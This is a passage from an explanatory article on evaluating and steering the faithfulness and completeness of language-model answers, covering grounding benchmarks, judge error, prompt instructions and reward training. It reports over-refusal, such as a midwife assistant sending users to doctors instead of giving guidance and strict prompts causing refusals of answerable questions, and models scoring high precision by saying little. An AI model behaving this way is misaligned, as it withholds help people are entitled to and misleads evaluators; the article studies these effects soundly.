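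Summary A would probably pass because, though short, it does answer the request for a summary. C would pass too and B would fail, so the benchmark would give A and C the same mark even though C has twice the coverage. The all-or-nothing rule also favours short answers. If each claim has an independent 98% chance of being supported, an answer with five claims passes 90% of the time and one with twenty passes 67%.

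The eligibility check was too weak to offset this, at least in the first version. Jacovi and colleagues showed the judges only the request, because that worked better than including the document, so the judges couldn't check what an answer had left out. The check lowered scores by about 1 to 5 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. In a trial on 450 labelled answers, a third of them apparently ineligible, GPT-4o, one of the three judges, missed about 81% of the ineligible ones. An answer was disqualified only if all three judges rejected it, so the check can't have caught more than about a fifth of them.

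For the second version, Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. In their results from December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 69.0% and 69.9%, effectively tied given margins of about two points. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, so newer models were not necessarily better. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.2 was leading with 76.17%, but this figure is second-hand and the model is no longer among the newest.

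### Vectara's leaderboard and the answer rate

Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents, runs a leaderboard on which models summarise articles. It reports a *hallucination rate*, the share of summaries with unsupported content, and an *answer rate*, the share of articles that the model summarised at all. The company has replaced the original articles with a larger and harder set. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that the leaderboard has run since 2023 and originally used Vectara's own detection model as the judge. Because existing detectors had limitations, the Vectara team also built FaithJudge, which gives a language model examples of hallucinations marked by people before it judges a new output.

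The hallucination rate covers only the articles that a model summarised, so it means little without the answer rate. Suppose one model summarises 950 of 1,000 articles and 5% of its summaries contain an unsupported claim, while another summarises 700 with a rate of 3%. The first model produces about 902 summaries without unsupported claims, compared with 679 from the second, despite its higher hallucination rate. The second model may also have skipped the hardest articles, in which case 3% understates how often it would hallucinate if it summarised all 1,000.

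The same effect appears in real scores from the part of the FACTS suite in which models answer short questions with a search tool. When Claude 4.1 Opus attempted an answer, it was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. But Claude left 26.9% of the questions unanswered and Gemini left 4.4%, so Claude answered 65.0% of all questions correctly and Gemini answered 83.8%.

An answer rate measures how often a model refuses, not how much its answers cover. A one-sentence summary with a single safe claim counts as answered and has no hallucinations, so a model could do very well on both of Vectara's measures with such summaries. Measuring coverage would also require a list of what each article's summary should contain.

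### A test with a complete list of facts

Santillana used fixed rules to derive such lists from Formula 1 timing data instead of writing them by hand. For an *undercut*, in which a driver tries to gain time by stopping for fresh tyres before a rival, the rules produce the facts that an explanation should contain: the lap on which each driver stopped, whether the move worked and how much time it gained.

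He built 7,253 such tasks from 157 races, but compared the models on a sample of only 207. Each model received the data and a request, in English, Spanish or Portuguese, to explain a decision using only that data. Another language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and a program checked them against the facts. These are the English and Portuguese results:

| Model | English: precision | coverage | F1 | Portuguese: precision | coverage | F1 |
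|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |

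Precision varies by less than 0.1 in this table, while coverage varies by more than 0.4, so the models look much alike if judged on precision alone. In Portuguese, Grok has the highest precision and the lowest F1, which Santillana presents as his main example of a model scoring well on precision by saying little.

Two details weaken that example. Five of the six models have a Portuguese F1 between 0.608 and 0.648, so Grok is last by a small margin, and Santillana gives no confidence intervals. In English, Grok has the highest F1 of the six, so its low coverage depends on something about the Portuguese task. Some of the difference may come from a content filter at the company hosting Grok and DeepSeek, which blocked 71 of the 207 English inputs for both. Santillana left these out, so the English scores compare models on different sets of tasks. But even if Grok had missed every fact in the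 blocked tasks, its English coverage would have been about 0.55 (assuming they contained a typical number of facts), still above 0.46.

He repeated the comparison on weather forecasts, where the full record has only a few facts such as temperature, wind and the chance of rain. The most precise model was again not the most complete, although he describes the effect as milder. When he asked for summaries of whole races, the opposite problem appeared. DeepSeek covered 0.42 of the facts with a precision of only 0.49, because much of its narrative couldn't be confirmed from the data.

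An obvious objection is that nobody had asked the models to be complete. Santillana therefore gave five of them, in English, a second prompt that asked for every fact the data supported. Mean coverage *fell*, from 0.60 to 0.47:

| Model | Coverage, neutral prompt | Coverage, prompt asking for every fact |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
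| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.42 | 0.52 |

Most of the fall comes from Grok. Without it, the mean hardly changes (0.55 and 0.52), with two models improving and two getting worse. Santillana concludes that asking for completeness doesn't close the gap, which fits these numbers. He also refers to a loss of precision, but mean precision rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.87. He doesn't explain why asking for every fact cut Grok's coverage by two thirds, which is an odd result. I would not conclude that such prompts generally reduce coverage until someone examines Grok's outputs or repeats the test.

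Small models that Santillana fine-tuned on the task did far better than any of these, with an F1 of about 0.98 even for one with a billion parameters. He trained them on explanations generated by a template from the same kinds of facts that the metric checks, so they had learned to state exactly those facts. He says the real test would be on text outside the templates. In another experiment, he gave GPT-5.4 mini a list of its contradicted claims and missing facts and let it revise, which raised its precision from 0.640 to 0.881. This method only works where a program can already produce the complete list.

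No person checked the scores in this single-author preprint. On 120 explanations, the automatic score correlated only moderately (0.55) with the verdicts of an independent judge, GPT-5.5. Replacing the claim extractor with DeepSeek left the ranking of the models unchanged, but a simpler pattern-based extractor lowered the English precision of Grok and DeepSeek by about 0.1, which is more than the gap between the most and least precise models in the table. The checker also misses kinds of claims it wasn't programmed to extract. For example, one model wrote that a driver was protecting his teammate Verstappen in a title fight. The data mentioned neither Verstappen nor a title fight, but the explanation still received a perfect score for support.

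### How far to trust the judge

A complete list of facts settles what to look for, but in most evaluations a language model still decides whether the source supports a claim, and it is often wrong. Cheng and colleagues compared their two judges with human ratings of 320 answers. From the rates they report, one can work out that people considered 252 of the answers grounded and 68 ungrounded:

| Judge | Grounded answers wrongly rejected | Ungrounded answers wrongly accepted |
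|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69 of 252 (27%) | 22 of 68 (32%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 of 252 (17%) | 35 of 68 (51%) |

When GPT-5 rejected an answer, the human raters agreed only 40% of the time. At these error rates, a model whose answers were all grounded would score about 78% on FACTS Grounding, barely above the leading score of 76.17% in March 2026. A model whose answers were all ungrounded would still score about 42%, yet OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. Disqualified answers may explain part of this gap, but the judges' error rates probably also differ from model to model, in which case nobody can use these figures to correct the leaderboard. The published margins of about two points reflect only the choice of prompts, not judge error.

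A judge's instructions strongly affect its verdicts. When Jacovi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one verdict on a whole answer, it accepted 94% of ungrounded answers. When they had it label each sentence and quote the evidence for it, it accepted 32%, but the share of good answers it rejected rose from 1% to 17%. They also found that judges rated their own outputs about 3% higher than those of other models, which is why the benchmark uses judges from different companies.

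Judging coverage is no easier. For the image questions, the automatic judge's estimates of how many essential facts an answer covered had a rank correlation of 0.64 with human estimates. When it marked an answer as covering too little, it was correct about 65% of the time.

Some of the disagreement comes from the people, as it did with the clinicians in Chung and colleagues' study. But a judge can also accept a claim as supported just because it is true, a mistake that careful people avoid. A judge could easily do this with B's sentence about doxycycline and sunlight. Under the FACTS instructions, judges may use only trivial world knowledge, and an evaluator can test whether they comply by including some true claims that the source doesn't contain.

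### Claim splitting and other checks

The splitting rule can change a score as much as the judge can. If a splitter divided each of B's nine supported claims in two and left the other three whole, B's precision would rise from 0.75 to 0.86 (18/21), even though the summary is the same. If it divided only the unsupported claims, precision would fall to 0.60 (9/15). Systems in a comparison therefore need the same splitter, and the evaluator should check that it doesn't divide one system's style more finely than another's, for example by breaking up long sentences more than bullet points.

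Splitting a summary into very small claims can also hide errors. Suppose a summary says the ward stopped ramipril because the patient's kidney function had worsened, but the letter mentions both events without connecting them. If the splitter produces "the ward stopped ramipril" and "the patient's kidney function worsened", the letter supports both claims, and the unsupported causal link is never checked. Causes, dates, conditions and negations should stay attached to the statements they modify.

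An evaluator can check the whole pipeline by first running texts with known scores through it. Santillana tested a template that produced only true statements, which scored 1.0, and a version with deliberate errors, which scored 0.59. Other useful tests are a one-claim answer, which should score well only on precision, and a full copy of the source, which should score well on both measures.

People should then label a random sample of claims, without knowing which system wrote them. The sample needs enough unsupported claims to estimate how many the judge misses, and since these are rare, it makes sense to include more of them on purpose and correct for that afterwards. If the judge accepts a share $s$ of the supported claims and a share $u$ of the unsupported ones, the precision it measures is $sP+u(1-P)$, so the true precision is approximately

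$$P=\frac{\text{measured precision}-u}{s-u}$$

With $s=0.95$ and $u=0.30$, a measured precision of 0.82 corresponds to a true precision of 0.80. If the judge accepted half of the unsupported claims, the same measurement would correspond to 0.71. The correction is only valid if $s$ and $u$ are similar for all the systems compared, which is worth checking by labelling some claims from each.

Average scores can also hide poor answers. Santillana computes F1 from a model's average precision and average coverage. If half of a model's summaries are perfect and the other half state only one fact out of ten, with no errors, its average precision is 1.0 and its average coverage is 0.55, which gives an F1 of 0.71. Computing F1 for each summary and then averaging gives 0.59. Neither figure shows that half of the summaries leave out nine facts in ten, so it helps to look at the distribution of scores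 and the number of claims per answer as well as the mean.

Finally, the software that runs the test can cause a low score. When Santillana sent too many requests at once, some claim extractions failed, and his program recorded them as zero coverage. This reversed the order of two models until he ran the extractions again. A reasoning model also needed a larger output limit because its reasoning had been using up the space for its answer. Results should include separate counts for failed extractions, blocked inputs, truncated answers and cases in which the model declined to answer.

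## Changing the balance by instruction

An instruction is the cheapest way to move a model's balance, because it needs no training. Let $d$ be the document, $q$ the request and $i$ the instruction. A model with weights $\theta$ writes an answer $y$, consisting of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, with probability

$$p_\theta(y\mid i,d,q)=\prod_t p_\theta(y_t\mid i,d,q,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Changing $i$ can change every factor on the right, but $\theta$ stays the same. Suppose the model is summarising the hospital letter and has just written "the ward stopped her ramipril". Without an instruction, it might continue 60% of the time with "because" and a reason that isn't in the letter. With the instruction "use only the letter", that might fall to 20%. The summaries would be more precise on average, but one in five would still contain an invented reason. Nothing in this process compares the sentence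 with the letter. The instruction works because the model learned in training that answers following such words usually keep to the source.

### The main kinds of instruction

| Instruction | Example | Expected precision | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the source | "Use only the letter." | Rises | Falls if the model also drops valid inferences |
| Decline if the answer is absent | "If the letter doesn't contain the answer, reply 'Not in the letter'." | Rises, mainly on unanswerable questions | Falls if the model declines answerable ones |
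| Cover every point | "Include everything in the letter about her medicines." | Falls as less certain claims come in | Rises |
| Keep it short | "Answer in one sentence." | Rises, unless the question contains a mistake | Falls |
| Quote before answering | "Copy the sentences you rely on, then answer." | Rises | Falls if the quotation misses something |
| Label outside material | "Put anything that isn't in the letter under 'General knowledge'." | Falls on a strict count, though the reader can tell the two apart | About the same |

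Real models don't always behave as expected. Santillana's prompt asking for every fact, for example, lowered mean coverage.

Developers often combine several of these instructions. *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses two prompts for answering questions from retrieved passages. The plain prompt is "Answer the QUESTION using the CONTEXT below." The guarded prompt restricts the model to the context, gives it "I don't know" as a reply when the answer is missing, and asks for one short sentence. If the guarded prompt produced fewer unsupported claims, a developer couldn't tell which of the three changes was responsible.

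Systems also differ in how strictly they hold a model to its source. *Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three levels of grounding. In best-effort grounding, the evidence is merely available to the model. Soft grounding discourages unsupported claims. Hard grounding requires the system to support, cite, revise or withhold every claim, which may reduce coverage when the search fails or an automatic checker wrongly rejects a claim. A prompt can include this requirement, but enforcing it takes a check outside the model.

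Asking a model to quote first is meant to make it find its evidence before it answers. Canedo (2026) tested this in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, using questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database. On scales from 0 to 1, asking for the evidence before the answer instead of after it slightly raised the score for faithful evidence, by 0.028, and slightly lowered the score for correct answers, by 0.021. A model can also quote the right sentence about ramipril and still add a false reason for stopping the drug.

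*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) took a more roundabout approach. It presented the source as a narrator's statement and asked for the narrator's opinion. For the letter, the prompt would ask which antibiotic the patient had "according to the ward doctor". The idea was that a memorised answer is less useful when the question is about someone's opinion. The paper also added examples to the prompt in which the source contradicted well-known facts, so the correct answer had to come from the source. These were the most effective prompts it tried, but the models it tested are long out of date.

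### Tests of source-only instructions

Canedo also compared a strict prompt, which told models to answer using only the provided facts, with a permissive one that also let them use their own knowledge. He ran 125 questions on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored each answer by its word overlap with a reference answer. When the prompt contained no facts, the average score was 0.299 with the permissive prompt and 0.035 with the strict one. A reworded strict prompt scored 0.019. Low scores are desirable for the strict prompts, because a model restricted to the provided facts has nothing to answer from when there are none.

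When Canedo supplied facts about an unrelated subject, the models scored 0.231 under the permissive prompt and 0.005 under the strict one. Canedo reports that the models failed to detect the wrong facts, and a wrong answer scores as badly as a refusal, so the low score doesn't show that models under the strict prompt recognised the problem and declined. Supplying the right source therefore matters more when the prompt tells the model to use only that source.

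He couldn't determine how much the strict prompt reduces performance when the facts are correct. That prompt required a fixed layout with an answer and a list of evidence, while the permissive prompt allowed free text. Changing how the scoring program handled answers without the expected layout reversed the result.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, come closer to measuring this cost. They inserted invented facts into long texts based on Balzac's novels and asked about stated facts, inferences from them, and things the text didn't mention. Their standard prompt already limited models to what they could clearly infer from the text. The stricter version added a reply for missing information ("Not mentioned in the text or story"), a ban on assumptions and the words "Don't make it up." The table gives the percentage of correct responses with the standard prompt,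 then with the stricter one:

| Model | Stated facts | Inferences | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the lost accuracy a "safety tax", but only GPT-5 mini lost much. DeepSeek improved by 4.5 points on missing information and lost 0.7 on stated facts, and the other two models hardly changed. GPT-5 mini lost more accuracy when the text filled its whole input. In that case, its accuracy fell from 89% to 72% on stated facts and from 88% to 68% on inferences, while it rose from 73% to 90% on missing information. Some of this gain is misleading, because a model that refused every question would score 100% on missing information.

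Whether the stricter prompt is worthwhile depends on how much harm an invented answer does. Suppose the source states the answers to 80 of 100 questions. At GPT-5 mini's average rates, the stricter prompt loses about 4.9 correct answers and prevents about 3.1 invented ones. If the lost answers all become refusals, the prompt is worthwhile when an invented answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. With the longest texts, it loses 13.6 correct answers and prevents 3.4 invented ones, so the ratio has to be above 4. The clinical letter had a ratio of 9, so the stricter prompt would make sense there at either set of rates, but it wouldn't for brainstorming.

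It isn't clear which of the added words had the effect. The standard prompt gave models no set reply for missing information and required an answer on every line, so giving them a way to decline may account for much of the improvement. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili expect that softer wording would recover some correct answers but also allow more invented ones, though they didn't test this. They also tested only cheaper models from 2025.

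### Asking for a short answer

Brevity should raise precision if the model leaves out its least reliable claims, as it seemed to do in the short biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied. But a short answer may also leave out a correction the reader needs. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Giskard, tested 17 models with questions in English, French and Spanish, many of them based on satirical articles. The premise of one question was that a foreign country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election, and in response a model invented a secret agreement between France and Italy.

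The researchers compared neutral instructions, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", with several requests for brevity, such as "Answer the question briefly". Asking for brevity made a statistically significant difference in 11 of the 17 models, and resistance to misinformation fell by up to 20%. In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's own account of the result, Dora (2025) suggests that a good rebuttal takes more words than a short answer allows. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate this effect from others the wording may have.

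These questions came without a source document, so the result concerns factuality, not faithfulness. Le Jeune and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, and the models they did test are now old. Even so, the same thing could easily happen with a document. Suppose someone asks how many days of penicillin the patient has left. A correct answer has to explain that she is allergic to penicillin and had doxycycline instead, but "five days" fits a request for a few words much better. An instruction that limits length should therefore allow a longer answer when the question needs correcting.

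### Fuller answers for midwives in Zanzibar

In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) tested the opposite kind of instruction on an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The assistant runs offline on an Android device and answers questions using 87 clinical guideline documents. With its original prompt, it often told the user to see a doctor instead of giving first-line guidance. Ren wrote a new prompt, G1, with rules such as "Never decline a clinical question" and an instruction to give concrete treatment steps before advising referral. Ren then added G2, which laid out the steps of a consultation.

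G1 and G2 are not restrictive instructions. G1 requires citations and forbids invented doses, but lets the model name standard drugs and use general medical knowledge when the supplied passages aren't relevant. The study is therefore evidence about the effect of asking for fuller answers, and the prompt may have led to some of the additions it counts.

To separate the model's behaviour from search errors, Ren supplied up to three correct guideline passages for each of 2,989 questions. Three models answered under three conditions: the original prompt, G1, and G1 with G2. Gemma 4 E4B and Gemma 3n E4B are small enough to run on the device, and Qwen3.5-397B is a much larger model for comparison. An automatic detector flagged suspicious answers, and GPT-5 then sorted each flagged answer by its main fault:

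| Model | Prompt | Unsupported additions | Contradictions | Omissions | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | original | 28 | 51 | 63 | 27 |
| | G1 | 55 | 44 | 26 | 7 |
| | G1 + G2 | 58 | 48 | 36 | 20 |
| Gemma 3n | original | 96 | 91 | 47 | 14 |
| | G1 | 105 | 88 | 30 | 103 |
| | G1 + G2 | 113 | 88 | 44 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5 | original | 59 | 16 | 9 | 1 |
| | G1 | 90 | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| | G1 + G2 | 22 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

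For Gemma 4, G1 reduced refusals from 27 to 7 and omissions from 63 to 26, while unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55. Ren describes this as converting refusals into additions, which fits the totals, but the totals don't show that the same questions changed category. The other models don't follow this pattern. Qwen's additions rose by 31, although it had only one refusal that could have been converted. Gemma 3n's refusals rose from 14 to 103, even though the prompt told it never to refuse. The table includes only flagged answers, so a change in what the detector flagged may partly explain this increase.

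The fall in Qwen's additions from 90 to 22 with G2 is probably misleading for the same reason. For each model and prompt, Ren had GPT-5 check 50 of the answers that the detector had passed, and used the results to estimate the share of all answers that contained a contradiction or an unsupported addition. Across the three prompts, this share rose from 19.1% to 23.1% to 53.9% for Gemma 4, from 27.1% to 45.7% to 47.2% for Gemma 3n, and from 48.2% to 83.7% to 96.0% for Qwen.

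Ren sets these estimates aside because GPT-5 counted medically sound statements that were missing from the three passages, which penalises long answers. That is reasonable for finding medical errors. Here, though, a statement missing from the source is an unsupported addition, so these estimates better measure whether the models kept to their source. They are rough, since each rests on 50 answers and a strict judge. Longer answers also fail more easily, as with the all-or-nothing marks in FACTS Grounding, so precision may have fallen much less than these estimates suggest, if it fell at all.

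Ren separately tested the complete system, including its search, on 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya. With G1, the share of Gemma 4's answers that only referred the user elsewhere fell from 32.7% to 3.2%. Its coverage of key facts listed by physicians rose from 0.139 to 0.279, but its potentially harmful answers also rose, from 12.8% to 15.7%. The other small model, Gemma 3n, did worse. An automatic judge rated 4 of its answers as dangerous with the original prompt, 11 with G1 and 15 with both additions. With both additions, Qwen's coverage rose from 0.295 to 0.553 and its potentially harmful answers fell from 8.3% to 4.2%. The same instructions can therefore improve one model and make another more dangerous, though no clinician has confirmed these ratings.

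### One question about the discharge letter

Suppose the family doctor asks, "When can she restart ramipril?" Three facts in the letter are relevant: the ward stopped the drug, her kidney function worsened, and she needs a kidney blood test within a week. Without an instruction, a model might write, "The ward stopped her ramipril because her kidney function had worsened. She can restart it after two weeks." The letter gives neither a reason for stopping the drug nor a restart date, so it supports two of the answer's four claims, and the answer's precision is 2/4. The answer leaves out the blood test, so its coverage is 2/3.

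Here are hypothetical answers under four instructions:

| Instruction | Possible answer | Precision | Coverage | Error removed | Error invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use only the letter." | "The ward stopped her ramipril. Her kidney function worsened." | 2/2 | 2/3 | The invented reason and date | The doctor isn't told that the letter gives no date |
| "If the letter doesn't contain the answer, reply only 'Not in the letter'." | "Not in the letter." | – | 0/3 | The invented reason and date | It withholds everything useful, including the blood test |
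| "Cover everything in the letter that matters here." | "The ward stopped her ramipril. Her kidney function worsened. She needs a kidney blood test within a week and can restart if it is normal." | 3/4 | 3/3 | The missing blood test | An invented rule for restarting |
| "Answer in one short sentence." | "After her kidney blood test." | 0/1 | 0/3 | The invented reason and two-week date | It treats the letter as if it said when to restart |

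A longer instruction could combine their advantages: "Answer from the letter. If it answers only part of the question, give that part and state what is missing. Include any test, allergy or warning that affects the answer. Don't supply reasons or conditions that the letter doesn't give." A good answer would then be, "The letter gives no date for restarting ramipril. The ward stopped it, her kidney function worsened during the stay, and she needs a kidney blood test within a week." This covers all three facts and adds nothing beyond the letter. Testing would show whether a particular model would write it.

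### How instructions go wrong

The instruction "Use only the letter" leaves unclear whether the model may draw inferences from the letter. The patient went home on 9 March and needs a blood test within a week, so a summary could reasonably give 16 March as the deadline. A model that takes the instruction literally might leave the date out. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's stricter prompt permits clear inferences in one rule and bans "any assumption, inference beyond the text" in the next, so a model could interpret the two rules together in more than one way.

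*RefusalBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models decline when they should, has a clearer rule. Its prompt forbids outside knowledge but calls for common-sense inference and basic arithmetic on the supplied passages. However, it also tells the model to answer only if a complete answer is possible. That makes sense for the benchmark, but on the ramipril question it would make the model leave out the blood test.

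Conflicts between the system prompt and the user's request are harder to foresee, because the developer can't know what users will ask. Suppose the system prompt limits the model to what the letter says, and the patient asks for everything she should know about doxycycline. If the letter doesn't mention sunlight, including it breaks the developer's rule, and leaving it out ignores part of her request. The developer could settle this in advance by writing a system prompt that allows general information under a separate heading or has the model tell the patient where to find it.

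Instructions can interfere with each other even when nobody intends them to conflict. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general-purpose rules to prompts for two small open models. With the rules at the end of the user prompt, only 9 of Qwen 2.5 7B's 30 answers passed checks on their citations and content, down from 26. This was a small test on an old model, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance. The effects varied with the model, the task and the position of the rules, but stricter rules about output format improved data extraction for both models.

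Restrictions can also remove warnings that the reader needs. A source-only rule excludes the advice about sunlight, and a length limit may exclude even the penicillin allergy. G1 requires immediate safety advice in emergencies, even if the model is unsure about everything else. An exception like this will produce some unsupported additions, so the developer should decide which warnings justify it and how to label them.

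Adding more restrictions may lead a model to decline questions it could answer. *What the LLM Should Not Say* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about brain recordings. The assistant had its highest exact accuracy when the prompt included all of its background material and scientific restrictions, but it did slightly worse on a strict measure of safe responses than with a shorter prompt. The paper suggests that the extra restrictions may have turned some conditional answers into refusals. It also considers whether irrelevant examples distracted the model, or whether the difference was due to chance, since it sampled only one answer each time. It proposes including only the restrictions relevant to each question.

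### Comparing wordings on held-out cases

Before writing prompts, the developer should decide how serious an unsupported addition, an omitted fact and a missed warning would each be, and list the relevant facts for every test case. The cases should resemble real requests and include questions that the source answers fully, partly and not at all. Some should contain a false assumption, and some should need a warning. Commey recommends at least 100 cases for an early system and 50 to 200 for a set that developers run after every change, with larger samples where errors are more serious.

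The developer then splits the cases into one group for improving the prompts and a held-out group for the final comparison. Questions about the same document belong in the same group, or the final test will partly reuse material that shaped the prompts.

The prompts being compared should differ in one respect at a time, such as whether they allow the model to decline, and should ask for the same layout. A version with no special instruction shows the default balance. Canedo's first experiment changed both the facts and the prompt, giving the strict prompt to models that had facts and a more permissive one to models that had none. The facts appeared to reduce accuracy on harder questions, but he retracted the finding after testing both groups with the same prompt. Writing each instruction in several ways, as Le Jeune and colleagues did, also helps keep the result from depending on one phrase.

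Every wording should be tested on the same cases, with the same model version and settings, and more than once if the answers vary. The scorers, again unaware of which wording produced each answer, should record precision, coverage and missed warnings. They should count refusals of answerable questions separately from invented answers to unanswerable ones, because combining the two counts would hide the problem Ebrahimzadeh and Salili found with GPT-5 mini. Reading the failures on the development cases then shows what to change. Commey describes this work as a loop of defining requirements, testing, diagnosing failures and fixing them.

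For the final comparison, the developer can score each held-out answer with the penalties chosen at the start and compare the wordings case by case. Suppose a new wording does better on 12 of 100 cases, worse on 4 and the same on 84. If the two wordings were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the new wording is promising but not clearly better. Rare errors need a larger sample, because even if none of 100 answers is dangerous, the true rate could still be about 3%.

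The developer should use the held-out cases only once for each decision. Trying twenty prompts on them and keeping the best would favour a wording that happened to suit those cases. The developer should also record the exact prompt and model version with the test results, and repeat the comparison when the model changes. A wording that works with one model may do harm with the next, as G1 did with Gemma 3n.

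## What an instruction cannot change

Even the best of several wordings of an instruction may leave too many unsupported additions in a model's answers. A better wording may exist, or training may have made those additions so likely that no ordinary instruction can reduce them enough. It is worth finding out which before paying for retraining.

### How a reward shifts the odds

Developers who train a model on a reward $r$ usually also penalise it for moving too far from the version they started with, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Without the penalty, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero if they are the same. For a prompt $x$, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

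$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started. The best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the equation for $r(x,y)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training can't change the first term, and the KL divergence is never below zero, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$.

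For any two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, $Z(x)$ cancels out:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

The left side is the *log-odds* of the first answer against the second. It is zero if the two answers are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose a model summarising the hospital letter can write "the ward stopped her ramipril" or a fuller version, "the ward stopped her ramipril because her kidney function had worsened". The letter doesn't give a reason, so the fuller version is unsupported. Before training, the model is equally likely to write either. The reward for the fuller version is higher by 2, perhaps because raters liked the explanation. With $\beta=0.5$, training adds 4 to its log-odds. The instruction "use only the letter" is worth 3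 in the other direction:

| | Log-odds of the fuller answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, no instruction | 0 | 50% |
| Before training, with the instruction | −3 | 5% |
| After training, no instruction | 4 | 98% |
| After training, with the instruction | 1 | 73% |

The instruction is as strong after training as before, but the default it has to offset is much stronger. A developer who tested only the trained model would see the invented reason in 73% of the summaries and could easily blame the instruction's wording.

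The formula doesn't limit how strong an instruction can be. An instruction worth 6 would reduce the probability of the fuller answer to 12%, and so would the original instruction if $\beta$ had been 2 instead of 0.5.

The example assumes that the reward ignores the instruction, as it would if raters compared the two summaries without seeing the system prompt. If raters do see "use only the letter" and prefer the supported answer by 2 when it is present, training on prompts with the instruction subtracts 4 from the log-odds. They fall to −7, and the fuller answer appears less than once in a thousand summaries. If those raters have no preference, the log-odds stay at −3 and the probability at 5%. An instruction therefore remains as effective, or becomes more so, if training includes prompts with similar instructions and rewards compliance.

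Real training only approximates this optimum. It also changes weights that affect every prompt, so a preference for fuller answers can spread to prompts that weren't in the training data. DPO's optimum has the same form, with a reward implicit in its preference pairs.

### Documents that contradict what a model has learned

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) followed a default of this kind through several stages of training. They studied whether models accurately report claims that conflict with what the models have learned, and did not study fuller answers.

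Their dataset, FaithConflict, contains 940 pairs of documents that are identical except for the central claim. In one pair, the *confirming* document concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, and the *opposing* document concludes that they should sleep on their stomachs. The documents average 264 words and present the claim as the finding of a large study by several institutions. Each model had to summarise the document in one sentence. A faithful summary reports the claim even if it is false, because the reader has asked what the document contains. The main measure is

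$$\text{FaithGap}=\text{faithful share on confirming documents}-\text{faithful share on opposing documents}$$

A model that is bad at summarising will do badly on both kinds of document, so the gap between the two will be small. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim at full strength, with or without a separate note of disagreement. Another language model judged the summaries, and its verdicts on faithfulness matched the majority of five human annotators on each of 100 test items.

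Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from eight model families. Every checkpoint was faithful to confirming documents at least 94% of the time. All were less faithful to opposing documents, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest drop, from 99.0% to 66.7%. Larger models often had larger drops than smaller ones in the same family. For example, Llama-3.1 70B dropped 26.1 points, while the 8B version dropped 7.2.

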